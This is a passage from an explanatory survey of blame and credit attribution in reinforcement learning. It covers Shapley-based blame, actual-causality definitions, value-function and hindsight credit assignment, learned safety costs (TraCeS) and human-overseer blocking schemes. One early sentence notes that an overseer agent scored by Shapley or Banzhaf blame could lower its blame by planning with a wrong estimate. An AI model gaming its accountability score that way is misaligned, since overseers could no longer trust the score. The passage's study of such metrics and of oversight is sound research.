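Marginal contribution assigns a total blame of 2 for a loss of 1 on the road with bays, and none on the road without them. The Shapley value always distributes exactly the whole loss, but it has another defect. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all of these properties:

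- The blame adds up to the whole loss.
- Agents who contribute equally get equal blame.
- Agents who contribute nothing get none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that works better alongside what the others are actually doing.

The Shapley value lacks the last of these. In their first experiment, one agent steered a figure through a grid with dangerous cells, and a second agent could override it for a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using an estimate of how often the first would act well. Under marginal contribution and average participation, it received the least blame when this estimate was correct, as one would expect. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it did not, because those methods also count how its policy would have worked beside a perfect first agent, which needs no overrides. An overseer scored by either of these two methods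 could therefore reduce its blame by planning with an inaccurate estimate of the agent it oversees.

The researchers conclude that no single method is best. They also require that, when the agents' policies are only partly known, uncertainty should never increase any agent's blame. Methods that met this requirement assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew.

These scores apply to policies on average, not to one crash. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, start from the record of a single crash. For each moment and each group of vehicles, they compute the risk of a crash if that group had acted as safely as possible, the others had done what they actually did, and every vehicle had acted as safely as possible from then on. They then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the vehicles. The risk is Q for the vehicles' actual joint action when the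 group is empty, and V when the group contains every vehicle. The difference is therefore the action term of the risk identity, which the method can divide among the drivers. They applied the method to three crash scenarios from the US road safety agency, rebuilt in a driving simulator.

Agents also react to one another, which makes it harder to determine what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because an antidote in the wine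 would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

They therefore add an information test, which allows an action to be part of a cause only if its agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined alternative. They also require that a cause and the changes it relies on contain nothing superfluous, which excludes the bodyguard, since changing the assassin's action alone is enough. They tried this on Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two of the actions that the Halpern-Pearl definition counted as parts of a cause failed the information test. Correcting for both problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method.

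Finding such causes requires searching many combinations of actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) describes a tree search for this. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of one action into the part that comes through other agents' responses and the part that comes through the environment. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) aims to account for what each agent was able to do. It also covers agents that know they will be held responsible, such as a driver who weighs a shorter journey against the penalty for a collision.

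Recent work applies these ideas to teams of language-model agents. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an auditing system that combines degrees of causation with a list of each agent's duties. On failed runs of a team solving school mathematics problems, the system reduced the error in assigning responsibility from 0.589, for a language model acting as judge, to 0.170. The correct answers in this test came from a version of Chockler and Halpern's definition that takes duties into account, so the result shows that the system can apply the definition but not that the definition is right. In some failures there may be no faulty step to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the name *diffuse causation* for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Better records don't help in such cases, because only the agents together caused the harm. Banning any one of their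 actions would forbid something reasonable.

### What the agent could have known

In *AUDITA*, an agent that followed every duty and still got a wrong answer made an *honest error* and is not culpable. Chockler and Halpern similarly distinguish responsibility from blame. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1, yet deserve no blame if he could not have known about its fatal side effect. They define the *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

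The risk identity depends on knowledge in the same way. In the pedestrian example, the road was already wet when the car set off, and the wetness counted as luck only because the car didn't know about it. Suppose the car put the probability of a wet road at 0.9, and that late braking always fails on a wet road and always works on a dry one. Prompt braking fails with probability 0.65 on a wet road and 0.15 on a dry one, so the car's estimate of its overall risk is 0.60. For a judge who knows that the road was wet, late braking raised the risk from 0.65 to 1. The action term is then 0.35 instead of 0.30, and the final luck term disappears.

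The shift can be much larger. Suppose a car holds its speed toward an obstacle hidden behind a bend. In hindsight, that decision has an action term of 1. If only one such bend in a thousand hides an obstacle, the decision added at most 0.001 to the risk, given what the car could observe. A shield has to use the second figure because it can act only on those observations.

Diao and colleagues apply decision-time judgment to language-model agents that use tools. In one example, a shopping agent selects the wrong product, checks whether it is in stock, and keeps using it after a message has revealed the mismatch. They hold the agent responsible for the selection and for ignoring the message, but not for the stock check, because nothing had yet shown that the product was wrong. The judging model processes the whole run to propose suspect steps, then judges each selected step again using only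 what the agent could see at the time, so that later evidence can't influence the verdict.

Judging an agent only by what it knew would excuse a car that never checked its surroundings. Chockler and Halpern point out that in law, what matters may be what a doctor should have known. Someone then has to decide what the agent should have known, and no record contains that judgment.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, included such a standard in his 2016 definition of catastrophe. A judge labels whole transcripts of what an agent observed and did, and should mark one as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Christiano also assumed that some policy never produces a marked transcript, whatever the environment does. Without the two conditions this would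 be false, because an environment can always produce a crash that no driver could avoid, as the Tartu simulator did when it placed a vehicle inside the car. An unforeseeable collision therefore goes unmarked, even though it is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but the agent doesn't have to devote all its effort to guarding against remote dangers. Christiano added that a person may not recognize a disastrous action by a very capable system, so the judge would need help from other AI systems.

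### Training an agent to avoid blame

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, built such a judgment into a learning algorithm. In his example, a camper can light a fire at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an unsafe site, which is easier to reach, for a reward of 20. A fire at the unsafe site burns down the forest. If the camper doesn't burn it down, a pyromaniac eventually will, and the reward for losing the forest is −100 in either case. The safe site therefore yields −90 and the unsafe one −80, so an agent that maximizes reward burns down the forest. Under the but-for test, the agent's fire didn't cause the loss, because the forest would have burned down anyway.

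Herlau's agent uses a causal diagram that the designer draws in advance. After a fire, it applies a Halpern-Pearl definition to find the actual causes. For each cause, it estimates the number of steps until that event after its chosen action, T, and after the action that would have delayed the event longest, T⁺. Its blame is 1 − T/T⁺. The algorithm carries the longest known delay forward, so good behavior after a fatal mistake doesn't erase the blame, but returning to a safe state does. The agent's penalty is 100 times its largest blame for any cause of the fire.

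In 50 training runs, an ordinary learning algorithm ended with an average return of −80, and Herlau's agent, which camped safely, ended with about −90. Herlau's agent assigned a blame of 0.989 to its own unsafe fire and 0.002 to the pyromaniac's. When actions sometimes had no effect, these figures were 0.741 and 0.016. The agent thus learned which events it controlled, but only in one tiny world, and only because the diagram already contained the variables that mattered. Measuring blame by time also ignores severity, so a driver who makes a crash worse without making it happen sooner would get no extra blame.

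### Why every method needs a model

All these judgments depend on what would have happened otherwise, which transition probabilities alone can't determine. In the street example, suppose the car always brakes as well as possible. Over 1,200 trips it hits 60 pedestrians if it drives fast and 12 if it drives slowly. Suppose it drove fast and hit someone. If the 12 pedestrians hit at low speed are all among the 60 hit at high speed, the probability that this person would have escaped at low speed is 48 in 60, or 80 percent. But a slower car reaches the crossing later and may meet different pedestrians. If the 12 are all different people, the probability is 100 percent. Both accounts fit the same crash rates. Either way, lower speed would probably have saved this pedestrian, although driving fast had an action term of only 0.04. The action term measures how much risk the speed added when the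 car chose it, and is a poor guide to whether the crash would have happened without it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues handle this with a *structural causal model*, which expresses each event as a fixed function of earlier events and a random input. To find out what would have happened if one action had been different, they keep the random inputs from the actual run, change that action and recompute the later events. Several such models can reproduce the same probabilities but give different results for the changed action, so the researchers have to choose a class of models that rules out some implausible answers.

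In a simulator, an engineer can save the random numbers and replay the crash with one action changed, provided the simulated pedestrians and drivers react as real ones would. Algorithms that learn from recorded data have to estimate what the recordings leave out. Pan and Schölkopf, for example, train a neural network to represent nature's choices, because the transition probabilities are usually unknown. After a crash on a real road, nobody has the random inputs, so investigators can only reconstruct what the pedestrian would have done if the car had arrived a second later.

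## How a learning algorithm divides blame among past actions

An investigator has one crash to explain, but a learning algorithm usually trains on many simulated runs, where the same mistake can recur until its effect is clear. In the earlier example, a car held 20 meters per second until it hit an obstacle. Suppose the crash ended a run of 250 decisions and brought a penalty of −1, and the car received no other reward. The root-cause action was holding speed 42 meters from the obstacle, the 21st decision from the end. Training methods differ in how much of the penalty they assign to that decision and in how many crashes they need to assign it correctly.

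### Blame by distance in time

The simplest training method, a plain *policy gradient*, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action in the run. It then makes the action slightly more likely if the total is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. The further the total is from zero, the larger the change. In this run the only reward is the penalty, so all 250 actions become less likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action k steps before the last one gets 0.99ᵏ times as much blame as the last, which is 0.134 times as much at 200 steps.

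The root-cause action, 20 steps before the last, gets a blame weight of 0.818, less than any of the 20 useless decisions that follow it in dead-end states. The root-cause action receives 0.9 percent of the run's total blame. The 20 decisions after it together receive 20 percent, and the 229 harmless decisions before it receive 79 percent.

Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, give an example in which a good action gets more blame than the bad ones. An agent on a grid walks through three squares of fire, picks up a diamond and reaches the exit. It loses points for fire and gains them for diamonds, but it receives the total only at the exit, and here the total is negative. Picking up the diamond was the best action available in its square. But it came after the fire, closer to the end of the run, so the update lowers its probability more than the probability of walking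 into the fire. Similarly, the car that braked too late for the bus gets more blame for its 17 steps of full braking than for its earlier decisions to hold speed.

Over many runs, these errors cancel. Harmless actions turn up in crashes no more often than their alternatives do, while the mistake turns up far more often than the safe choice, so only the mistake becomes less likely in the long run. But this may take a very large number of runs. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method strengthens whatever came before a reward, whether or not it had any effect. Learning is slow wherever that is a poor guide to causes. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) names tasks that demand precise behavior as a bad case, because one wrong action can spoil the result and the correct actions before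 it then get blamed too. Discounting doesn't help, because a discount factor assumes that recent actions matter more, whatever they did (*Beyond Temporal Proximity*, 2026).

### Blame by change in prospects

Most current methods also learn a *value function* V(s), an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect from state s if it goes on acting as it does now. (The V in the risk identity assumed the safest possible behavior from s onward. This one assumes the agent's present behavior.) After each step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the estimate for the next state. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

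δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

A negative error means the step left the agent worse off than the estimate predicted. If the policy gradient uses these errors instead of the raw totals, an action becomes less likely only when the agent's prospects worsened as it took that action.

Suppose an agent in s₀ makes a mistake one time in ten and otherwise finishes the run safely with a reward of 0. The mistake leads through a chain of dead-end states, s₁ to s₄, to a crash in s₅ that gives a reward of −1. With γ = 1, the correct values are −1 for s₁ to s₄, where the crash is certain, and −0.1 for s₀. The error for the mistake is then 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. The next three steps have errors of 0 because the crash is equally certain before and after each one. The last step's error is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 because the value of s₄ already included the crash, so all the blame falls on the mistake in s₀.

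The algorithm has to learn this value function, however, and it learns from crashes. Suppose that all its estimates start at 0 and that it corrects each one by the full error. The errors in successive crashes are then:

| Crash | s₀ → s₁ (the mistake) | s₁ → s₂ | s₂ → s₃ | s₃ → s₄ | s₄ → s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
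| 4th | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first crash, the last action gets all the blame, as it does under the rule that bans the last action. The blame then moves back one step per crash and reaches the mistake in the fifth. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, this kind of learning needs a number of runs proportional to their length. For the car with its 20 dead-end states, the blame would reach the mistake in the 21st crash if every run passed through the same states. Real programs need more crashes because they correct their estimates by only a fraction of the error each time, but a neural network carries each correction over to similar states, which reduces the number needed.

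Programs also shorten the wait by passing part of each error back to earlier actions at once. In a common version, an action gets the error from its own step, plus γλ times the next error, plus (γλ)² times the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a value function that has learned nothing yet, an action 20 steps before the last gets 29% of the last action's blame, and one 200 steps before gets about five millionths of it. So until the value function is roughly right, the blame is even more concentrated at the end of the run than in the plain policy gradient.

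If the algorithm replayed the recording backward from the crash, the −1 would reach s₁ after a single crash. But it would also reach s₀ and every state before it, because one crash doesn't show that s₀ had a way out. The algorithm learns that only from runs that passed through s₀ and ended well. Learning the value function therefore takes both crashes and safe runs, usually many of each. Those crashes are tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. This training may not even end the crashes, since in one experiment with human overseers, agents that learned from penalties alone kept causing catastrophes.

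Even a perfect value function can miss the root-cause action because, like Pan and Schölkopf's split between skill and luck, it compares each step with what the agent usually does. If the agent always makes the mistake in s₀, every error in the run is 0, and no action gets any blame until the agent tries the other one, whose error is +1. If the policy that crashes into a wall after turning a corner sometimes drives straight on instead, its value drops when it turns, and the turn gets the blame. Blaming the turn is reasonable in training, because avoiding the corner does improve that policy, but it would make a shield forbid a harmless turn.

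### Reading blame back from the outcome

Value functions have another weakness when nothing between the mistake and the crash looks wrong. Suppose a car chooses at random between two roads at a fork, and one leads to a collapsed bridge. The roads look the same to the car for 200 steps, so its value function must give both the same estimate, −0.5. The estimate at the fork is also −0.5, so the choice of road produces no error. The error appears only when the bridge comes into view.

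Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome instead. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Let h(a|s, Z) be the probability that it took a in s, given that the run went on to collect the total reward Z. The credit for the action is

(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, Z)) · Z.

Every crash at the bridge began with the wrong road, so h for that choice is 1 and its credit is (1 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.5. A small steering correction on the way is as common in the runs that crashed as in the others, so its h equals its π and its credit is 0. In the chain, the credit for the mistake is (1 − 0.1) × (−1) = −0.9, the same as its temporal-difference error under a correct value function.

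A variant conditions on a later state instead of the total reward. It multiplies each later reward by h/π, the factor by which the action changed the chance of reaching the state where the agent received that reward. This also allows updates for actions the agent didn't take. In the chain, the other action in s₀ can't lead to s₅, so its factor is 0 and the penalty doesn't count against it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small problems, averaging results over 100 training runs. One problem resembled the fork, with a first choice, a stretch of states that look alike, and a final reward of +1 or −1. A method that relied on value estimates for the states in between failed to learn. Adding up the rewards of the whole run worked, but poorly once the researchers added random rewards along the way. The version that conditions on the final state held up best as this noise grew.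 The version that conditions on the total did only about as well as the ordinary method, because the noise also changed the totals.

All of this needs a good estimate of h, which usually comes from a second network trained to predict the agent's action from the state and the outcome. After a single crash, a network that fits the record perfectly would predict the recorded action with certainty at all 250 steps. The estimate of h would then be 1 for every recorded action, and each would get a blame of 1 − π(a|s), so the most unusual actions would get the most blame. The estimate falls back to π for the harmless actions only after training on more runs, some with crashes and some without.

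The policy keeps changing during training, and h changes with it. Schubert found that the estimate of h tended to lag behind the policy. When he supplied the exact h, the method clearly beat ordinary training on all his tasks. Adding runs collected by a different policy could make the estimate worse, which is a drawback for learning from records of past failures.

Alipov and colleagues tried the method with neural networks on Atari video games, where a direct version made almost no progress. Early in training, the second network hasn't yet learned to use the outcome, so its guesses are the same whatever happened. A positive total reward then pulls the policy toward those guesses, which does little harm, but a negative total, as after a crash, pushes the policy away from them until it always takes the action that the network considers least likely. To improve the method, they built the policy's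 own probabilities into the guess and replaced the raw rewards with temporal-difference errors. The revised method beat a standard algorithm on many games where assigning credit was hard and h was easy to learn. Velu and colleagues found that the ratio π/h swung widely during training. They estimated the ratio with three networks, one of which predicts the total reward, and their version learned the diamond-and-fire grid quickly while the simpler ones stalled.

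The variant that conditions on a state can also credit irrelevant actions. Suppose a car switches on its headlights and they are still on when it crashes. The crash state shows that the car took that action, so h is 1 and the action appears to have contributed. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that a later method, COCOA, reduces such spurious credit by conditioning only on what made the event rewarding, instead of on the whole state. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which estimate h by reading the outcome in their prompt.

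### Rerunning the crash with other actions

Li and colleagues compute credit by altering a recorded run. They replace some of its actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy, usually the agent's current policy, and work out how the run would have gone. Wherever the altered run has the same state and action as the recorded one, they reuse the recorded result, including the effect of chance. Everywhere else, they draw a new result. The recorded total reward minus the new total is what the replaced actions contributed together, and the Shapley value divides it among them. In the chain, replacing the mistake gives an average total of −0.1 instead of −1, so the mistake again gets −0.9. The steps inside the chain get 0, because replacing them changes nothing.

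Their first test separates skill from luck. The agent's first action chooses a branch. On one branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward, and on the other, a coin flip does. The last action should get no credit on the luck branch, and the first action should get more credit for leading to the skill branch than to the luck branch. None of the earlier methods they tried got both right. In training with runs of 100 steps, several of those methods matched or beat the new one when rewards had no noise. With noise added, the new method beat them all.

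In a second test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row and could give up at any step for a smaller reward. Every other method failed by the time the chain reached 15 steps, although each began with one recorded success. The new method still learned in a roughly constant number of runs, but it made 16 reruns for each real run, so it used more simulation in total. Its success also declined in the longest chains, because reruns that replace actions at random almost never preserve a long sequence of correct choices.

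The choice of baseline changes how credit is divided among the steps of a single run. Li and colleagues scored a 13-step run in which an agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. All 13 steps got nearly equal credit when the baseline acted at random, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline already knew how to walk to the goal.

Redrawing events can also spread blame to harmless decisions in driving. If a rerun replaces a harmless steering correction early in the run, the car ends up a few centimeters away, in what counts as a different state. The method then redraws every later decision, including the one that was the mistake. A redrawn decision is a mistake only one time in ten, so replacing the steering correction seems to prevent the crash. If each of the 229 decisions before the mistake shifts the car in this way, the Shapley value splits the 0.9 equally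 among 230 decisions, about 0.004 each. The tests would not reveal this problem because they used small grids and chains, where most replacements leave the state unchanged.

A program that can identify which event explains an outcome can move the reward to that event. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* does this with a learned model of how events explain one another, leaving the total reward unchanged. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* goes further and marks each step as either relevant or irrelevant. This labeling comes closest to what a shield needs, but it requires a model that can already identify the relevant steps.

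### When the only signal is a verdict on the whole run

Sometimes a designer can't write a penalty, because no sensor measures the thing to avoid. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane, which is fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no fixed limit on it matches this judgment. A person watching the recording can still say whether the drive was acceptable, but that label applies to the whole trajectory and doesn't show which step was at fault.

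Their system, TraCeS, learns a cost for each step from these labels. It assumes that violations are *monotone*, meaning that once a run has become unacceptable, nothing later makes it acceptable again. This is true of crashes. It would be false for a rule that allows a car to make up for a fault, for instance by returning to its lane quickly enough. Under the assumption, the probability that a run is still free of violations can only fall as the run goes on. A small recurrent network, which reads the run step by step and keeps a summary of it, estimates the factor by which each step lowers this probability. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor. For an invented run of four steps:

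| Step | Probability of no violation so far | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The factors multiply to 0.19, and the penalties add up to 1.66, which is −log 0.19. Training adjusts the network until the product is close to 1 for acceptable runs and close to 0 for unacceptable ones.

The policy then has to keep the share of acceptable runs at or above a chosen level d, which Low and colleagues set to 0.9. Standard algorithms for learning under a safety limit can handle an average of sums but not an average of products. *Jensen's inequality* connects the two, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If the average total cost stays below −log 0.9, about 0.105, then the average estimated probability is at least 0.9. The reverse doesn't hold,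 so training can make the policy more cautious than it needs to be. For example, if 95 percent of the runs have an estimated probability of 1 and the others 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

Low and colleagues bound this gap by the variance of the estimates divided by 2ε², where ε is the lowest estimate that can occur. They acknowledge that ε can be so small in long runs that the bound is useless, but the error is on the side of caution. The level itself is a more serious limitation for catastrophes, because a policy that meets d = 0.9 may still produce an unacceptable run one time in ten. The guarantee also covers the network's estimates rather than the true labels, and violations occur during training.

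### How well it works

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run forward without going too fast. Each step had a safety cost of 0 or 1, and a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. TraCeS was not given the costs or the limit. After training, its average total cost was within the limit on all 12 tasks. A simpler baseline that also had to learn both the costs and the limit stayed within it on five. A standard algorithm that was given the true costs and the limit exceeded it on five tasks, mostly by small amounts.

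| Task | TraCeS: cost | Reward | Labeled runs | Baseline: cost | Reward | Labeled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17.1 | 1,611 | 2,993 | 284.2 | 1,620 | 6,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 2,373 | 2,749 | 99.7 | 2,624 | 6,000 |
| Ant | 19.5 | 2,885 | 4,657 | 20.3 | 3,097 | 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 2,211 | 5,735 | 16.7 | 2,491 | 6,000 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 568 | 8,832 | 13.3 | 569 | 6,000 |

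TraCeS's best results are in the first two rows. On Walker2d, the baseline was safer and better at the task. On CarRun, the baseline matched TraCeS with fewer labels and a lower cost. RLSF, an earlier method, learns the cost but must be given the limit. It got a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 2,798 on Walker2d, though it used 15,227 labeled runs.

The number of labeled runs also understates the amount of labeling. In these tests, each run got a label every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, for whether it had stayed acceptable up to that point. A Hopper run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so 2,993 runs can mean about 150,000 labels. The researchers had also trained the network on existing labeled data beforehand. With only one label per run, for 5,000 runs, the cost stayed within the limit on two of four tasks, was slightly over on a third (26.6), and was about twice the limit on HalfCheetah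 (50.8). Wrong labels hurt some tasks more than others. With 1,000 labeled runs and 5 percent of the labels flipped, Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while the costs on three other tasks stayed within the limit.

A program produced all those labels from the hidden cost, but in one small study a person watched HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method was trained three times, each time with 100 labeled runs and no other reward. Afterward, the robot avoided falling in 66.7 percent of runs with TraCeS, 50.0 percent with RLSF and 33.3 percent with the baseline. The standard deviation for TraCeS was 17 points, so with only three training runs per method, the ranking could be due to chance.

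### Where the cost peaks

Low and colleagues compared the learned costs with the hidden cost to check whether they fall on the right steps. The learned cost usually peaked near the step where the hidden total passed 25, and was low on steps where the hidden cost was 0. They describe this as a localized notion of what drove the rejection. But the step that takes the total past 25 is often no worse than the steps that brought it to 25. If a robot runs too fast for 26 steps, the 26th completes the violation, but the other 25 were equally necessary.

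For a crash, the gap between the root cause and the assigned cost can be larger. Suppose a person labels the braking car's run every 20 steps, and one checkpoint falls when the car is 10 meters from the obstacle. The car hasn't hit anything, so the correct label is "no violation yet." The network then learns that the run was still acceptable at 10 meters, so it has no reason to lower the probability at 42 meters, where the root-cause action was, and the cost falls on the impact instead. More frequent labels locate the impact more exactly and move the cost further from the cause.

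A single label at the end of the run constrains the network less. Every run in which the car holds speed at 42 meters ends in a crash, so a drop there fits the labels as well as a drop at the impact. The labels fix only the product of the factors, so nothing in training favors one over the other. Low and colleagues accept that many sets of costs fit the same labels, and they present theirs as a training signal, not as the true cost of each step. A labeler could remove the ambiguity by marking a run as unacceptable from the moment the crash became unavoidable. Such labels are still monotone, but the labeler would have to know when that moment was.

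The misplaced cost matters less for training than for a shield. The training algorithm learns a second value function, for costs instead of rewards, and over repeated crashes this function carries the cost back from the impact to the decisions that led to it, as in the chain. A shield lacks this step, so if an engineer banned every state-action pair with a high learned cost, the ban would cover the last moments before the impact but still allow holding speed at 42 meters.

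### Violations that no single step contains

Low and Kumar, two of the three researchers behind TraCeS, had already built a forerunner of it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), which studied rules that depend on the recent past. In one task, a simulated car may spend at most three of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. In another, a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a limit. In the car task, the same state and action outside the zone can be permitted for a car that has just left it and forbidden for one that has already been outside for three steps.

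Their network also reads the run step by step and splits the probability that the run is safe into one factor per step. They trained it on about 400,000 script-labeled runs per task, and it classified 97 to 99 percent of runs correctly. The policy received the network's summary of the run so far and the current state. On nine tasks, the researchers aimed for 90 percent of runs to obey the rule. In the locomotion and car tasks, the policy became safe while still performing well, whereas the same algorithm without a safety rule soon settled on unsafe behavior. On three of those tasks, a policy that didn't receive the summary did worse. TraCeS cut the number of labeled runs from hundreds of thousands to thousands, mainly by labeling runs during training and choosing the ones its network was least certain about.

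Other researchers are trying to learn the rule from different kinds of judgment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the cost and its limit from preferences, so nobody has to judge a run in absolute terms.

To enforce a rule about the last 20 steps, a shield needs the recent past as part of the state, for example a count of the steps spent outside the zone, because a table of banned state-action pairs can't otherwise represent the rule. With that count included, the fourth step outside within 20 becomes an ordinary unsafe pair, and backward induction can find the earlier action after which the car could no longer get back in time.

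## Human overseers who must stop the agent in time

A person who watches the agent while it acts can block an action before it takes effect, which someone labeling recordings afterward can't do. Each intervention also labels one action in one state, which is closer to what a shield needs than a label for a whole run. But the label is correct only if the person intervened at the right step.

### Blocking an action and replacing it

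Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a scheme of this kind on three Atari video games:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person judges it in the current state of the game.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead.
3. The agent receives a penalty for that step in place of the game's reward.
4. The program records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
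5. After a few hours, the researchers train a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict the person's decisions from these records.
6. The Blocker replaces the person and checks every action the agent proposes from then on.

The Blocker is a shield that learns from examples which state-action pairs are unsafe. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, even if it blocked some harmless ones. They didn't train it to choose replacements for blocked actions. It either substituted a fixed action or made the agent choose again. When the agent had to choose again, the Blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so at least one action was always available. Two of the researchers watched the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down for them. The Blocker then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

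A character's death in a video game does no real harm, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table tennis game, it was moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

All three catastrophes are locally avoidable, meaning the agent can still prevent them just before they happen. The Pong agent, for example, can still move its paddle up just before it would enter the zone, so the overseer only has to recognize that a catastrophe is imminent and needs no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues left out catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, such as losing a point in Pong. Just before the agent loses a point, they explain, it often can't prevent the loss because its critical error came "hundreds of frames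 earlier".

A person who blocks the last action before such a catastrophe has labeled the right state-action pair. The experiments therefore tested whether a network can learn to imitate correct blocking, but not whether a person can recognize a mistake hundreds of frames before its consequences appear.

### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also blocked every catastrophe when used with other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

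In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still means 1,000 deaths in ten million frames. An earlier Blocker had allowed 0.002 deaths per frame because the classifier misjudged situations that the agent reached later in training. The researchers spent 20 minutes finding and correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames, then retrained the network, which cut the death rate twentyfold. These labels came from people watching a slowed-down game for a danger that was easy to see. Labels for mistakes whose consequences come much later would probably contain more errors.

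### Penalties without blocking

The same experiments tested the rule of punishing the outcome. A human overseer blocked one agent's catastrophic actions at first. The blocking then stopped, but the penalties continued. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward the agent could earn in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them in any of the three games.

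One possible reason is that the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it occasionally takes a very unlikely one. Another is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. To tell them apart, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent tried to enter the zone while the Blocker was still stopping it:

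| How the agent chooses | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which suggests that the agent was forgetting to avoid the zone. Once an agent reliably avoids the zone, its recent experience contains almost no penalties to reinforce that behavior. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy assigned to the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

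*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already described this pattern. It proposes a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. The method lowers the agent's estimates in proportion to the predicted risk. The network trains on separate stores of safe and dangerous states, so the dangerous examples stay in its data after the agent stops visiting them. On toy problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, and in the game Asteroids they had fewer catastrophes and higher scores than a standard agent. However, someone has to choose the number of steps, and if the mistake came earlier than that, the direct penalty covers only dead-end states.

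Penalizing crashes therefore makes them rarer but can't prevent them all. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders gives the example of a car that is penalized for running people over. Even after learning to avoid people, the car would hit a few more each time it forgot. Engineers can freeze the policy once it is good enough, as in the bottom right cell of the table, but a frozen policy can't learn from new situations.

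### The hours a person has to watch

Blocking avoids these crashes but takes up a person's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

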